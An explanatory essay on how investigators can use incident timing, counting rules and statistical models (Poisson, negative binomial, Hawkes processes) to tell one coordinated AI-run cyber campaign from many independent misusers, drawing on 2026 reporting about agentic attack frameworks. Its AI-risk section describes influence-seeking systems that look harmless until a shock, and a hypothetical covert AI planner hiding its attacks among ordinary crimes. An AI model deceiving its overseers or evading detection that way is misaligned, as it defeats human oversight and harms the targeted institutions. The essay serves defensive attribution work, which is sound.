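# Telling one coordinated AI campaign from many independent misusers: what the patterns of incidents can show

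## What is being asked, and the rival explanations

When harmful events rise together, investigators have to decide how many people or systems stand behind them. Police have long faced this question with burglaries, and banks with fraud. It now comes up for cyberattacks and online deception in a harder form, because AI tools let one operator do the work of many and also let many unconnected people do nearly identical work. (An operator is the person, group or AI system that decides what an attack does. An incident is one harmful event against one target, and it counts once however many reports or network sessions it produces.)

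Suppose a national cyber agency has logged 360 AI-assisted thefts and intrusions in one quarter. The victims include hospitals, a payroll company, three ministries and a few dozen small banks. Many of the break-ins involved the same kind of software, some happened within hours of each other, and nobody has claimed responsibility for any of them. The minister wants to know whether they are part of one coordinated campaign or the work of many independent misusers.

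American officials were in roughly this position at the end of 2026. On 1 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that it had responded to "numerous" intrusions that used agentic attack frameworks, software that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. It would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. The departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, among others, had disclosed breaches within a few weeks, and incident response firms were seeing 30% to 100% more breaches than the year before. Four days later the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns running since at least October but did not say who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

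The Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* relays a New York Times report in which some officials called China-linked hackers the most likely culprits for several of the government breaches. Officials and experts found it unusual for so many break-ins to succeed in different places at once. But "China-linked" is a label for a number of groups, so the number of operators is unknown even if the label is right. Greig cites Microsoft's evidence that more than one of these groups had adopted the same framework.

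### Six explanations

Coordination is dependence between incidents that arises because the actors planned their choices together or passed them to one another. A campaign is a set of incidents that one operator directs towards a common goal. People can coordinate without a single operator directing them, so evidence of coordination is not enough to show a campaign.

The most ordinary explanation is **independent misuse**. Many people have capable tools, and each chooses targets for their own reasons, without influencing the others. Under this explanation, incidents increase because more people can attack or because each attacker carries out more attacks. Independent incidents still cluster by chance, just as coin tosses produce streaks, so a quarter with several hundred incidents will include some days with alarmingly many.

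A **common cause** is an outside factor, such as a new flaw, a news event or a shared AI model, that makes independent actors behave alike. A run of American outages in November 2026 illustrates the idea, although the failures do not seem to have been attacks. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026) reported in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* that something broke on every weekday from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, including a nationwide halt to air travel and a Microsoft email outage. The director of national intelligence said the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was "fairly confident" that most of them came from a push to fix newly revealed flaws, with updates piling up on very old systems.

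If Kreps is right, the outages were uncoordinated but far from independent, because one rush to patch caused many of them. But the account has gaps. Officials traced the halt in air travel to cable replacement at a facility in Arkansas, which is a different kind of maintenance from patching, and Vasant Dhar of New York University told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

**Imitation** is one actor copying another's published or visible attack without contact between them. For example, a newspaper describes how thieves cloned a manager's voice to redirect a payroll, and the next week other thieves try it. Because one incident helps cause the next, the copies come after the original, an order that a common cause need not produce.

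Unconnected attackers may also have a **shared supplier**, who might sell stolen passwords, rent out servers or give away software. One example of such software is ARTEX, an open-source attack framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* cites an FBI notice that a variety of actors have used it since at least August 2026. A shared supplier is strictly a common cause too, but it deserves separate treatment because investigators can find the supplier, and because attacks that use the same software look so much like the work of one attacker.

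In a **loose collective**, the members know each other, if only by screen name. They share a working method or a list of targets and sometimes agree on a date. Their activity is coordinated, but it isn't a campaign because no one is in charge.

The last explanation is a **single planner**, human or AI, who chooses targets, times and methods by considering all the incidents together. The planner may be a small group. For example, iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. If the planner is an AI system, there may be no accomplice who could later confess.

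What an investigator should expect to find differs from one explanation to the next, though less sharply than one would like. (A controller is the server or account from which an operator directs agents or malware.)

| Explanation | Timing | Methods and infrastructure | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misuse | Chance bunching around the general rate | Varied, alike only where popular tools are alike | Each actor's own interests, with accidental overlaps |
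| Common cause | A jump soon after the outside event, then a decline | Alike where the event dictates it, otherwise different | Whoever the event exposed |
| Imitation | A delay after publicity, then a wave | The published details, mistakes included, without the unpublished ones | Victims who resemble the first one |
| Shared supplier | A start soon after the product appears | The same software or servers, with different habits once inside | Unrelated aims |
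| Loose collective | Bursts around conversations or agreed dates | Shared tricks, uneven skill | Common enemies, duplicated effort |
| Single planner | Whatever suits the goal, including an even spread | A common controller, unless the operator hides it | Little overlap, or more harm together than apart |

Many similar attacks can occur in the same week by chance, or because attackers exploit the same new flaw, copy each other, use the same popular tool or belong to the same chat group. A cluster alone is therefore poor evidence of a planner, and a planner who wants to stay hidden can avoid creating a cluster. Real waves of attacks are also likely to mix coordinated and independent activity, such as a state group running a campaign while many unrelated thieves use the same software.

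Showing that one operator ran a set of accounts also doesn't establish what the operator was trying to do. In August 2024, at least 37 accounts on the platform X posted very similar messages within a few hours in support of Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister in the middle of a defamation case. Headlines suggested that a foreign state was responsible, and her lawyer told the court that she might be its target. Thomas (2024), in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, examined the accounts and found what seemed to be an ordinary commercial bot network. The accounts argued both sides of American, Canadian and Australian politics, apparently drawing on a news feed, and their owner most likely aimed to sell them as fake followers. One operator probably did run them all, so people were right to see coordination, but they were wrong to think the operator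 had singled out Reynolds, because the accounts were responding to the day's headlines.

### How the answer changes the response

The FBI's advice in December 2026, as Skinner describes it, was to strengthen online applications, cloud services and the systems that customers and suppliers log in to. An agency can give that advice without knowing who is attacking. Against many separate misusers, those defenses are most of what can be done, along with limits on the tools and better policing in general, because arresting one of hundreds of attackers hardly changes the rate of attacks. If the attacks come from one source, the priority becomes finding the controller, arresting the people or shutting down the AI system, and cutting off its money and computing power, because an arrest can then end the wave.

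Investigators can make two kinds of error. They can treat the work of several operators as one campaign (a false merge), or treat one campaign as the work of several operators (a false split). After a false merge, they search for a single organizer who does not exist, and in the worst case a government retaliates against another state for the crimes of unrelated thieves. After a false split, each police force closes its own small case, and nobody asks what one operator might do with all the stolen money, passwords and computing time combined.

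The two errors do unequal harm. If an agency mistakes one campaign for many independent misusers (a false split), general hardening still gives some protection, but a planner who can see all the defenses can move to whichever targets remain weak. An agency that requires more evidence before linking incidents will make fewer false merges but more false splits.

### Two pictures of AI risk

Arguments about advanced AI make this question more important than it would be for ordinary crime. AI could do lasting damage through failures that accumulate without anyone intending the overall result, or through a capable AI system that deliberately and secretly works towards control. People would read the same 360 incidents differently depending on which of these they had in mind.

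The first half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow loss of control. Machine learning gets better at improving whatever people can measure, and the measures stop matching what people wanted. Law enforcement, for instance, reduces complaints by suppressing them. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano offers this account in place of the stereotype of a single malicious system that takes its creators by surprise.

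The second half is more abrupt. Training may produce systems that seek influence, and for a long time their best way to get it is to be useful and look harmless. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. The shock grows, more systems fail, and society cannot recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. The systems don't need to share a plan or exchange messages. Each responds to the same moment of weakness, and that moment is a common cause in the sense above. Christiano concedes that the immediate consequences might be hard to distinguish from those of a conflict or the ordinary breakdown of a brittle system.

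In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes the two types by their causal pathways. On the decisive hypothesis, one superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The pathways differ in their source (one system or many), in how the damage spreads (almost everywhere, or through particular clusters of sectors) and in their pace. Kasirzadeh wants centralised control of advanced AI development to address the decisive risk, and a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their findings to address the accumulative one.

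A deliberate campaign can be part of a gradual breakdown, as in her main illustration of accumulation, which is set in 2040. Breaches that once looked isolated slowly form a pattern, and the final trigger is an orchestrated attack on power grids across three continents.

The hardest case for an investigator is a covert AI planner that hides among ordinary crimes, which neither Kasirzadeh nor Christiano quite describes. The takeover on Kasirzadeh's decisive path is overt, and Christiano's influence-seekers are many. A covert planner would be a single source, as on the decisive path, but from outside its activity would look like the accumulative path. Counting disruptions would not show which of the two was happening. Only signs of dependence between the disruptions could, and even those signs need a standard of comparison.

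### How to weigh a piece of evidence

In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, founder of Guardrail Technologies, said of the November outages that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". Marlin may be right, but the claim has no definite meaning until someone states how many such failures happen in an ordinary week. A null model provides that baseline by describing explicitly how incidents would look if the actors were independent.

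The simplest null model for the 360 incidents in the 90-day quarter assumes a constant average of four a day, with no incident affecting any other. Daily counts then follow a Poisson distribution. Suppose the worst day had ten incidents. Under the null model, the chance of ten or more on any given day is about 0.8%. This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model is true.

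This p-value makes the evidence for coordination look stronger than it is, because the analysts did not choose that day in advance. They noticed it because it was the worst of 90. The relevant figure is the chance that a quarter contains at least one such day, which is about 52% if the attackers are independent.

A small p-value wouldn't have settled the matter either. It is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if the incidents were independent, which people often mistake for the probability that the incidents were independent given the data. A poor fit is also evidence only against the particular null model tested. For example, a model that assumes a constant rate of incidents would fit poorly if independent attackers were less active on weekends.

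To compare two explanations one needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose the analysts judge that a planner who attacks in waves would produce at least one ten-incident day in 90% of quarters. The ratio of planner to independent misuse is then 0.90 / 0.52, or about 1.7. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, turns this into a change of opinion:

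posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the analysts' odds for a planner against independent misuse were 1 to 20 before the evidence (the prior odds), they are 1.7 to 20, or roughly 1 to 12, after it (the posterior odds). If these were the only two explanations, the probability of a planner would have risen from about 5% to about 8%. Even odds would require a ratio of 20.

The likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations. If a serious software flaw became public the evening before a burst of ten incidents, the burst is about as probable under a common cause as under a planner. The ratio between those two is then near 1, and the burst barely changes their odds. Evidence can therefore favor a planner over independent misusers without favoring a planner over a common cause. Marlin inferred that the outages had a shared underlying cause, such as a vendor, an update or a dependency,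 but did not infer an attacker.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. Thomas offers a rough one for influence operations, reasoning that covert state activity is a tiny fraction of what happens on any platform, so anyone who attributes a set of accounts to a state should have strong reasons. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, asked about six failures in a week, told the Los Angeles Times that a common agent behind all of them seemed very unlikely but that he couldn't rule it out, which amounts to a low but nonzero prior. There is no set of past cases from which to estimate how likely a covert AI planner is to be behind a national crime wave, so careful people will start with very different priors. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, someone who starts at odds of 1 to 20 for a planner ends at 5 to 1 in favour, while someone who starts at 1 to 2,000 ends at 20 to 1 against.

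## Building a usable record of incidents

The minister's 360 incidents were already counted. A real agency starts with alerts, complaints from victims, company blog posts and newspaper stories, many of them about the same events. Someone has to turn these into a list of separate incidents before a likelihood ratio can be meaningful, and the choices they make can create a cluster where none exists or break up a real one.

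### Deciding what counts as one

Organisations use Ivanti's Endpoint Manager Mobile to manage their employees' phones. On 29 January 2026 Ivanti disclosed two critical flaws that let an outsider run commands on the product's server without logging in. Telekom Security's *Mass exploitation of CVE-2026-1281 and CVE-2026-1340 in Ivanti EPMM* (2026) describes the flaws as significant drivers of incidents in several sectors, so they are a good example of a shared cause.

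GreyNoise, a company with more than 5,000 decoy sensors on the internet, recorded 417 sessions between 1 and 9 February in which someone tried to exploit the flaws. The sessions came from 8 internet addresses, and 346 of them (83%) came from a single address at PROSPERO, a Russian hosting network with a reputation for tolerating criminal customers. Sessions from that address used more than 300 browser identities, the lines of text that identify a visitor's browser to a website. The number of "attackers" in these data therefore depends almost entirely on whether one counts sessions, addresses or browser identities.

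| Unit | Count | Problem with using it to count attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 417 | One script can open hundreds |
| Browser identity | More than 300 | Software can change it at will |
| Address | 8 | One operator can rent several, and strangers can share one |
| Network | 4 to 7 | Unrelated customers use the same hosting company |
| Operator | Unknown | Sensors do not record who rents a server |

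None of the decoy sessions counts as an incident in the sense used here, because a decoy has no owner to harm. In 85% of the sessions, the attacker only checked whether a command would run. The actual incidents happened elsewhere. For example, attackers breached the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Dutch Council for the Judiciary. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the European Commission and the Finnish agency Valtori also said they were targets.

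Counting the wrong unit can also create a false alarm. GreyNoise recorded 269 sessions on Sunday 8 February, against an average of 21 a day over the previous week. But the seven minor addresses produced only 71 sessions in the whole nine days, so at least 198 of that day's sessions came from the PROSPERO address. A test that treated sessions as independent events would strongly reject chance, but it would have detected only an increase in one machine's activity.

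Addresses can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making different people look like one. Lists of suspicious addresses that circulated after the disclosure included four that belong to a commercial VPN, a service that passes many subscribers' traffic through the same machines. GreyNoise saw 29,588 sessions in 30 days from the block containing those four, none of which involved Ivanti. The VPN user who attacked Ivanti servers may well have been a different person from the one scanning for Oracle software. Even at the PROSPERO address, Ivanti made up only 9% of the activity, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so an analyst who started from the address would probably have attributed it to an Oracle attacker.

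Counting by target avoids most of this, but it needs some rules. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against schools and universities in which the attackers broke in by hand, looked around for a day, did nothing for two weeks and then installed an AI agent. That is one incident, although an alert log would show two bursts of activity. Sales of access are harder to count. Some of the Ivanti attackers left dormant software on servers, apparently to sell the access later. If a buyer then steals data, a second operator has done a second harm to the same victim. It seems best to record two incidents and note the link, because otherwise ten unconnected buyers would look like one operator who keeps getting in the same way.

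### Duplicates and dates

In October 2026 a China-linked espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used the attack framework ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) on 29 October. The news site CyberScoop published Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) a day later, and other outlets covered the campaign in the following weeks. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* dated the announcement 4 November and focused on Korean victims. Someone compiling a list from headlines could easily record that article as a new attack on South Korea.

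Analysts could also make the opposite mistake and merge separate attacks into one campaign. South Korean banks had suffered ARTEX attacks a few weeks earlier, which CrowdStrike says were separate. An analyst therefore has to include the attacks on Korean think tanks in the Vapor Panda campaign but exclude those on the banks, even though both used ARTEX against South Korean targets.

Each incident needs three dates: first activity, discovery and publication. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* counts three prominent ARTEX campaigns that researchers made public in October. A chart of publication dates would show nothing in September and a burst in October. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that Google's investigators had seen several groups using ARTEX since late August, and that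 the attacks on South Korean banks began in late September. A chart of first activity would look more like a tool spreading over two months.

Activity can also begin before anyone detects it. GreyNoise's sensors picked up their first attempt to exploit the Ivanti flaw on 1 February, three days after CISA had listed it as one that attackers were already using. When nobody knows when the activity began, the record should hold a range ("between 10 and 29 January") rather than the date of the first alert.

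### Clusters that come from looking

Press coverage can create false clusters, because once AI attacks are news, journalists attach other breaches to the story. Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), an article about attacks by AI agents, includes a November breach at JPMorgan Chase but acknowledges that nobody had confirmed AI was involved. A list of incidents built from such coverage would include the bank, making finance appear linked to the other targets.

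More subtly, a search can bias the record by selecting for similar incidents. According to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, the researcher Snorre Fagerland scanned the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source AI platform popular with hackers, and found about two dozen in malicious use. All of those cases involve Cairn because he was looking for it. If a national list included them alongside cases found in other ways, a test for shared methods would group them closely because of how he searched.

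A new detection rule can similarly distort the apparent timing of incidents. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a large company switched on CrowdStrike's new tool for discovering AI agents in August 2026 and found 18,000 on its machines, though it had approved only 300. These agents were running inside the company and were not attackers, but a graph of known agents would have jumped sixtyfold in a day with no change in the number running.

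That possibility applies to the most striking figures for AI-run attacks. The Vanguard USA (2026), crediting CyberScoop, reports that CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 "agentic adversary attacks" in September and 126 in October up to late in the month. If the second count ran to 29 October, the rate rose from 1.5 a day to 4.3, about 2.9 times as high.

It isn't clear what the figures count. Vapor Panda alone compromised about 140 organisations in October, by CrowdStrike's estimate, so 126 cannot be the number of compromised organisations. It might be the number of intrusions among CrowdStrike's own customers, or of separate operations. Other CrowdStrike figures use different units and don't extend the series. In early September its head of intelligence spoke of about 26 "agentic adversaries" tracked in 30 days, which is a count of actors (Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker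 intrusion times to minutes*). A Russian-language summary, *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), says CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions involving AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, but the summary appeared in mid-November, before the second half ended.

Suppose, though, that September and October used the same unit. The number of attacks a company observes is the number that happen multiplied by the share it detects, so

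rise in observed attacks = rise in actual attacks × rise in the share detected

If the share of attacks that CrowdStrike caught doubled between the two months, actual attacks rose a little under 1.5 times. Better detection could explain the whole increase only if that share nearly tripled, which means CrowdStrike would have been catching no more than about 35% of such attacks in September (leaving aside false alarms). A share that low is quite believable for a kind of attack that analysts had only just learned to recognise.

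Some evidence of a real rise doesn't depend on CrowdStrike's software. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's investigators encountered ARTEX while responding to break-ins, and that Amazon's decoy sensors recorded ARTEX agents from 3 October. This supports the conclusion that AI-run attacks became more common that autumn, but not that they tripled in a month. CrowdStrike could narrow the range by running October's detection rules over September's stored data and counting only customers it had in both months. Later counts will need the same adjustments, because CrowdStrike (2026) announced further detections for AI-related attacks in November.

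### What each observer can and cannot see

A security company sees only attacks on its customers, and attackers know this. For example, the Vapor Panda operator told the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. If CrowdStrike's customers are concentrated in certain industries or countries, the incidents it records will be too, whether or not attackers chose those industries or countries as targets.

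Victims have the best evidence of what happened on their own systems, including what was taken, but they rarely know what happened to anyone else. They may also miss an intrusion of their own. The dormant software on the Ivanti servers could have sat there for months without visible trouble.

Decoy sensors record indiscriminate attackers well but are poor at recording those who choose their targets. In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) compared decoys in 23 countries with a "telescope", a large block of unused addresses that passively records whatever arrives. Attackers interested in cloud services often avoided the telescope because no real services ran there. Among the decoys, addresses that internet search engines had once indexed drew seven times more exploits than addresses they had never indexed. In the Ivanti case, one published address, a home router in Gothenburg,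 never appeared in GreyNoise's data, and GreyNoise concluded that the attacker had kept it for selected victims.

Two sets of sensors can produce very different counts. GreyNoise recorded 8 source addresses for the Ivanti attacks up to 9 February, and the next day the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors the internet for attacks, reported more than 28,000. Part of the gap may come from what each counted, because Help Net Security's *Ivanti EPMM exploitation* notes that some of the activity Shadowserver saw was only automated scanning for vulnerable systems. The counts also came from different days and different sensors. Averaging them would be meaningless, and the difference between them does not show a sudden influx of attackers.

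Online platforms can connect accounts through logins, devices and payments, but only on their own services. AI providers can read the instructions an operator gave, and their logs have sometimes shown conclusively whether incidents belonged to one campaign. But no provider has a complete record when an operator uses models from several companies, as the man suspected of attacking the Korean banks did with DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI. An operator who runs a model on their own hardware, as Vapor Panda may have done, leaves no provider logs.

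Police can compel companies to hand over records and can compare the cases of victims who would never talk to each other. But police depend on what people report, and they tend to be late. For example, the FBI published its notice about ARTEX on 13 November, more than two months after the earliest activity it covered.

Nearly all these observers learn most from careless operators. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) explains that CrowdStrike could describe four previously unreported groups in detail because they had left their attack software in open directories. The hackers Fagerland described had left their control panels exposed. Any list of incidents will therefore underrepresent the kind of operator the minister is worried about, because a planner who can run hundreds of attacks in secret probably also knows to secure the server.

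### The record, and the tests to run on it

Before anyone runs a test, each incident needs at least the following.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Identity | One number per incident, with every report that describes it |
| Times | First activity, discovery and publication, as ranges where uncertain |
| Target | Organisation, sector and country |
| Outcome | Attempt only, access gained, or harm done |
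| Method | Way in, tools, later steps, and the evidence that AI was involved |
| Infrastructure | Addresses, hosts and controller, and whether strangers share them |
| Source | Who observed it, by what detection rule, and when that rule came into use |

An incident record is more useful when it keeps the observer's own wording next to the analyst's category. GreyNoise, for instance, uses one label for both Ivanti flaws, so readers can't tell from an entry copied from its data which flaw an attacker used.

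The suspected operator's name belongs in a separate file from the incident records. "Vapor Panda", for example, is a label for a conclusion CrowdStrike reached by comparing servers, malware and targets. If an analyst records that label as a fact about each incident and then uses it to test whether the incidents belong together, the result will repeat CrowdStrike's conclusion but look like independent confirmation.

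The agency should also write down its tests before it looks at the data, because 360 incidents offer many patterns to test, such as by hour, week, sector, country or tool. Suppose the analysts run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the attackers are unconnected. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test would have to reach 0.25% instead of 5%. This lowers the overall chance of a false alarm to just under 5%. Izhikevich and colleagues applied this correction to their decoy data and found that some differences between networks in earlier work were not statistically significant. Most of the earlier studies had not run statistical tests.

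The correction works only if the analysts know how many tests they ran, and people lose count because they do much of the testing by eye. When the analysts picked out the quarter's worst day, they knew they had chosen it from 90 days. But someone who scrolls through the list and stops at a week with incidents at four hospitals would have stopped just as readily at four banks, and no formula can recover how many patterns they would have found suspicious.

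The plan should name the unit, the period, the null model, the tests and the thresholds, and say how to treat incidents with missing dates. It should also set the rules for merging duplicates, because an analyst who already suspects a campaign will tend to merge some reports and split others in ways that support that suspicion.

Analysts can still explore the data without a plan, and in an emergency they will have to. A plan written in advance can miss a pattern nobody thought of. But a pattern found by exploring is only a lead until it has been tested on new data. The agency can search the first 45 days of the quarter for patterns, write down what it expects to see in the second 45 days if they are real, and only then examine those days. Splitting the data this way reduces statistical power somewhat, and the test can miss a real pattern if the attackers change their habits halfway through.

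## What the timing of incidents can show

Once every incident has a date of first activity, the easiest test is to count incidents by week and see how much the counts vary. The standard of comparison is again the Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. The test therefore only requires comparing the variance of the weekly counts with their mean.

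### The dispersion test

Suppose the agency's files hold 200 payroll frauds over 20 weeks. The weekly counts have a mean of 10 and a variance of 30. The variance divided by the mean, which Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016), in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data*, use as the definition of dispersion, is 3. A ratio above 1 is called overdispersion, and the test asks whether it is too far above 1 to be luck:

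(number of weeks − 1) × variance / mean = 19 × 3 = 57

If the frauds are independent and their rate is constant, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the 20 weeks because the mean is estimated from the same counts. The distribution has a mean of 19 and exceeds about 30 only one time in 20. The chance of a value of 57 or more is about 0.00001.

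The analysts can therefore reject the hypothesis that the frauds are independent and occur at a constant rate. They can't yet infer coordination, because unconnected thieves can produce a variance of 30 in several ways. For instance, the underlying rate may change from week to week. The variance of the counts is then the mean plus the variance of the rate, so with a mean of 10, the rate needs a variance of 20. A rate of 5.5 in half the weeks and 14.5 in the other half would be enough, and paydays might cause that.

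Thieves may also commit frauds in batches. If each one defrauds three companies in a week and then stops, the number of active thieves per week has a mean and variance of 10/3, and the variance of the fraud count is 3² × 10/3, which is 30 again. About 67 independent thieves would produce the result that seemed alarming. Coly and colleagues also list uneven sampling and reporting among the causes of overdispersion.

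The test can also miss a campaign. It takes its baseline from the weeks under suspicion, so a planner who commits ten frauds every week raises the mean and leaves no excess variance. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920), a statistical study of factory accidents, warned about a version of this problem. In its example of 10,000 cases, a Poisson distribution with a rate fixed in advance fitted the data only moderately well (p = 0.32), but one with a rate estimated from the data fitted very well (p over 0.9). An agency should therefore also compare its total with an earlier period. If the same 20 weeks of the previous year had six frauds a week, the agency would expect 120, and 200 would be a clear increase even if every week looked the same, though more thieves could also explain it.

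### True and apparent contagion

Greenwood and Yule had accident records for 648 women who made six-inch shells. Over five weeks, 447 of the women had no accident, 132 had one and 26 had three or more. A Poisson distribution with the same mean predicts 406, 189 and about 8, so the groups with no accidents and with at least three were both larger than predicted.

Some women may have been more liable to accidents from the start, or all the women may have started equal, and having one accident changed the chance of another. Later writers call these apparent contagion and true contagion, respectively. The same two explanations are possible for incidents. Some weeks or targets may carry more risk, or one incident may help cause the next.

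To model apparent contagion, give each unit its own rate λ. The unit's count k is Poisson:

P(k | λ) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Greenwood and Yule let λ vary between units according to what statisticians now call a gamma distribution, a flexible skewed curve that starts at zero:

f(λ) = c^r λ^(r−1) e^(−cλ) / Γ(r)

Here r and c set the shape and scale of the curve, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. To get the distribution of counts across all units, multiply the two expressions and integrate over λ. The terms containing λ combine into λ^(r+k−1) e^(−(c+1)λ), whose integral is Γ(r+k) / (c+1)^(r+k). This leaves

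P(k) = [Γ(r+k) / (k! Γ(r))] × [c/(c+1)]^r × [1/(c+1)]^k

which is the negative binomial distribution. Its mean is r/c and its variance is r(c+1)/c², so it is always overdispersed. For the shell workers it predicts 442 women with no accident, 140 with one and 21 with three or more, which is much closer. For the payroll frauds, r = 5 and c = ½ give a mean of 10 and a variance of 30. Greenwood and Yule admitted that they had chosen this curve for convenience and that nothing in the data favored it over other skewed curves.

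The contagion route starts from equal risks and lets events raise the rate. In the version that Pfeifer describes in *Pólya-Lundberg Process*, the rate at time t, after n events, is

λ(1 + αn) / (1 + αλt)

With λ = 10 a week and α = 0.2, the rate starts the week at 10. By the middle of the week, it has fallen to 5 if there have been no frauds and risen to 15 if there have been ten. The week's count follows exactly the negative binomial distribution derived above, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 10 × (1 + 0.2 × 10) = 30.

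The mathematicians Eggenberger and Pólya derived this distribution in 1923 from a model of contagion. Coly and colleagues credit William Feller with stressing in 1943 that Greenwood and Yule had found the same distribution from unequal risks. The two models match in more than their weekly totals because, as Pfeifer explains, the process with the rising rate is also a Poisson process whose rate was drawn at random from a gamma distribution at the start. A busy Monday may make the rest of the week busy, or it may only be a sign that the week was going to be busy anyway, and recording the frauds to the nearest second wouldn't separate the two explanations.

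### Data that can separate them

Each target's history over several periods can reveal more. In *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, Bates and Neyman (1952) asked whether minor accidents could identify people likely to have serious ones, for jobs such as flying where the first serious accident is often fatal. They assumed that each person has a fixed liability and that the expected numbers of accidents in different categories are in the same proportions for everyone. They proved that, given a person's total number of accidents, the split between categories does not depend on how liability varies in the population.

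Suppose a hospital group had eight incidents in 20 weeks, and both halves of the period were equally busy nationally. If the group's risk was fixed, the incidents should fall into the two halves like eight coin tosses, with a 2/256 (0.8%) chance that all eight land in the same half. Among several hundred organisations, a few will have such a history by luck, but if dozens do, and in different weeks, fixed differences in risk can't be the whole explanation. The test can detect contagion that wears off, because it leaves bunches of incidents in the histories of individual targets, but it can miss contagion that never fades, because a permanent effect looks like a general upward trend.

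Two families of models describe such bunches. In a Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process, every event raises the rate for a while:

rate now = background rate + the remaining effect of each earlier event

In a self-exciting process, such as a Hawkes process, each event makes further events more likely for a time. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) lists earthquakes, infectious disease and crime among the uses of these processes. In a Cox process, the rate of events also rises and falls at random, but the events do not affect it. For example, the burglary rate can vary with the weather, which burglaries do not change. Either kind of process could explain the payroll frauds. In a Hawkes process, a variance of three times the mean requires only that each fraud lead directly to about 0.42 others on average, if these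 follow within hours.

In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2011) fitted a self-exciting model to 5,376 residential burglaries in the San Fernando Valley of Los Angeles during 2004 and 2005. They estimated the probability that each burglary was triggered by an earlier one. For example, if the background rate at some place is 0.5 a day and yesterday's burglary next door adds 0.25, then a burglary there today has a one in three chance of having been triggered by yesterday's. The procedure uses these probabilities to re-estimate the background rate and the triggering effect, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

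The model classed 706 burglaries, or 13%, as triggered, and about 63% of those were at a house that burglars had already visited. The added risk was greatest in the first day or two, most likely because a single burglar was working through a neighborhood, so the model's "contagion" was partly one operator committing several crimes. Burglars who learned from each other about an easy street could have left similar traces. The model's "background" events, which nothing triggered, are just as ambiguous here, because they would include attacks that one planner spaced evenly across a country.

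That model let the background vary across the city and over time, but not in ways specific to one neighborhood. *Modeling and Estimation of Multi-Source Clustering in Crime and Security Data* (Mohler, 2013) combined a Hawkes process with a background that follows a Cox process, so that contagion and outside fluctuations are alternative explanations for the same weekly counts. The Chicago figures below come from a single police beat.

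| Data | Share of events attributed to contagion (± standard deviation) | Timescale of outside fluctuations | Timescale of contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime, Chicago | 55% (± 7) | 1.7 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| Violent crime, Chicago | 52% (± 7) | 1.5 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| Terrorist attacks, Northern Ireland | 50% (± 5) | 1.7 weeks | 9.3 weeks |
| Terrorist attacks, Israel | 12% (± 7) | 2.8 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
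| Civilian deaths, Fallujah | 23% (± 13) | 36 weeks | 4.9 weeks |

The share of events attributed to contagion is evidently a poor guide to how organised the offenders were. The model's estimate of that share was about half both in Northern Ireland, where organised paramilitary groups carried out much of the violence, and on a Chicago police beat, where the burglaries and car thefts presumably had many unconnected culprits.

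Mohler also tested the method on events simulated from a pure Cox process, which has no contagion. The model still attributed up to a sixth of the rate in busy periods to contagion. The figure for Israel could be the same kind of error.

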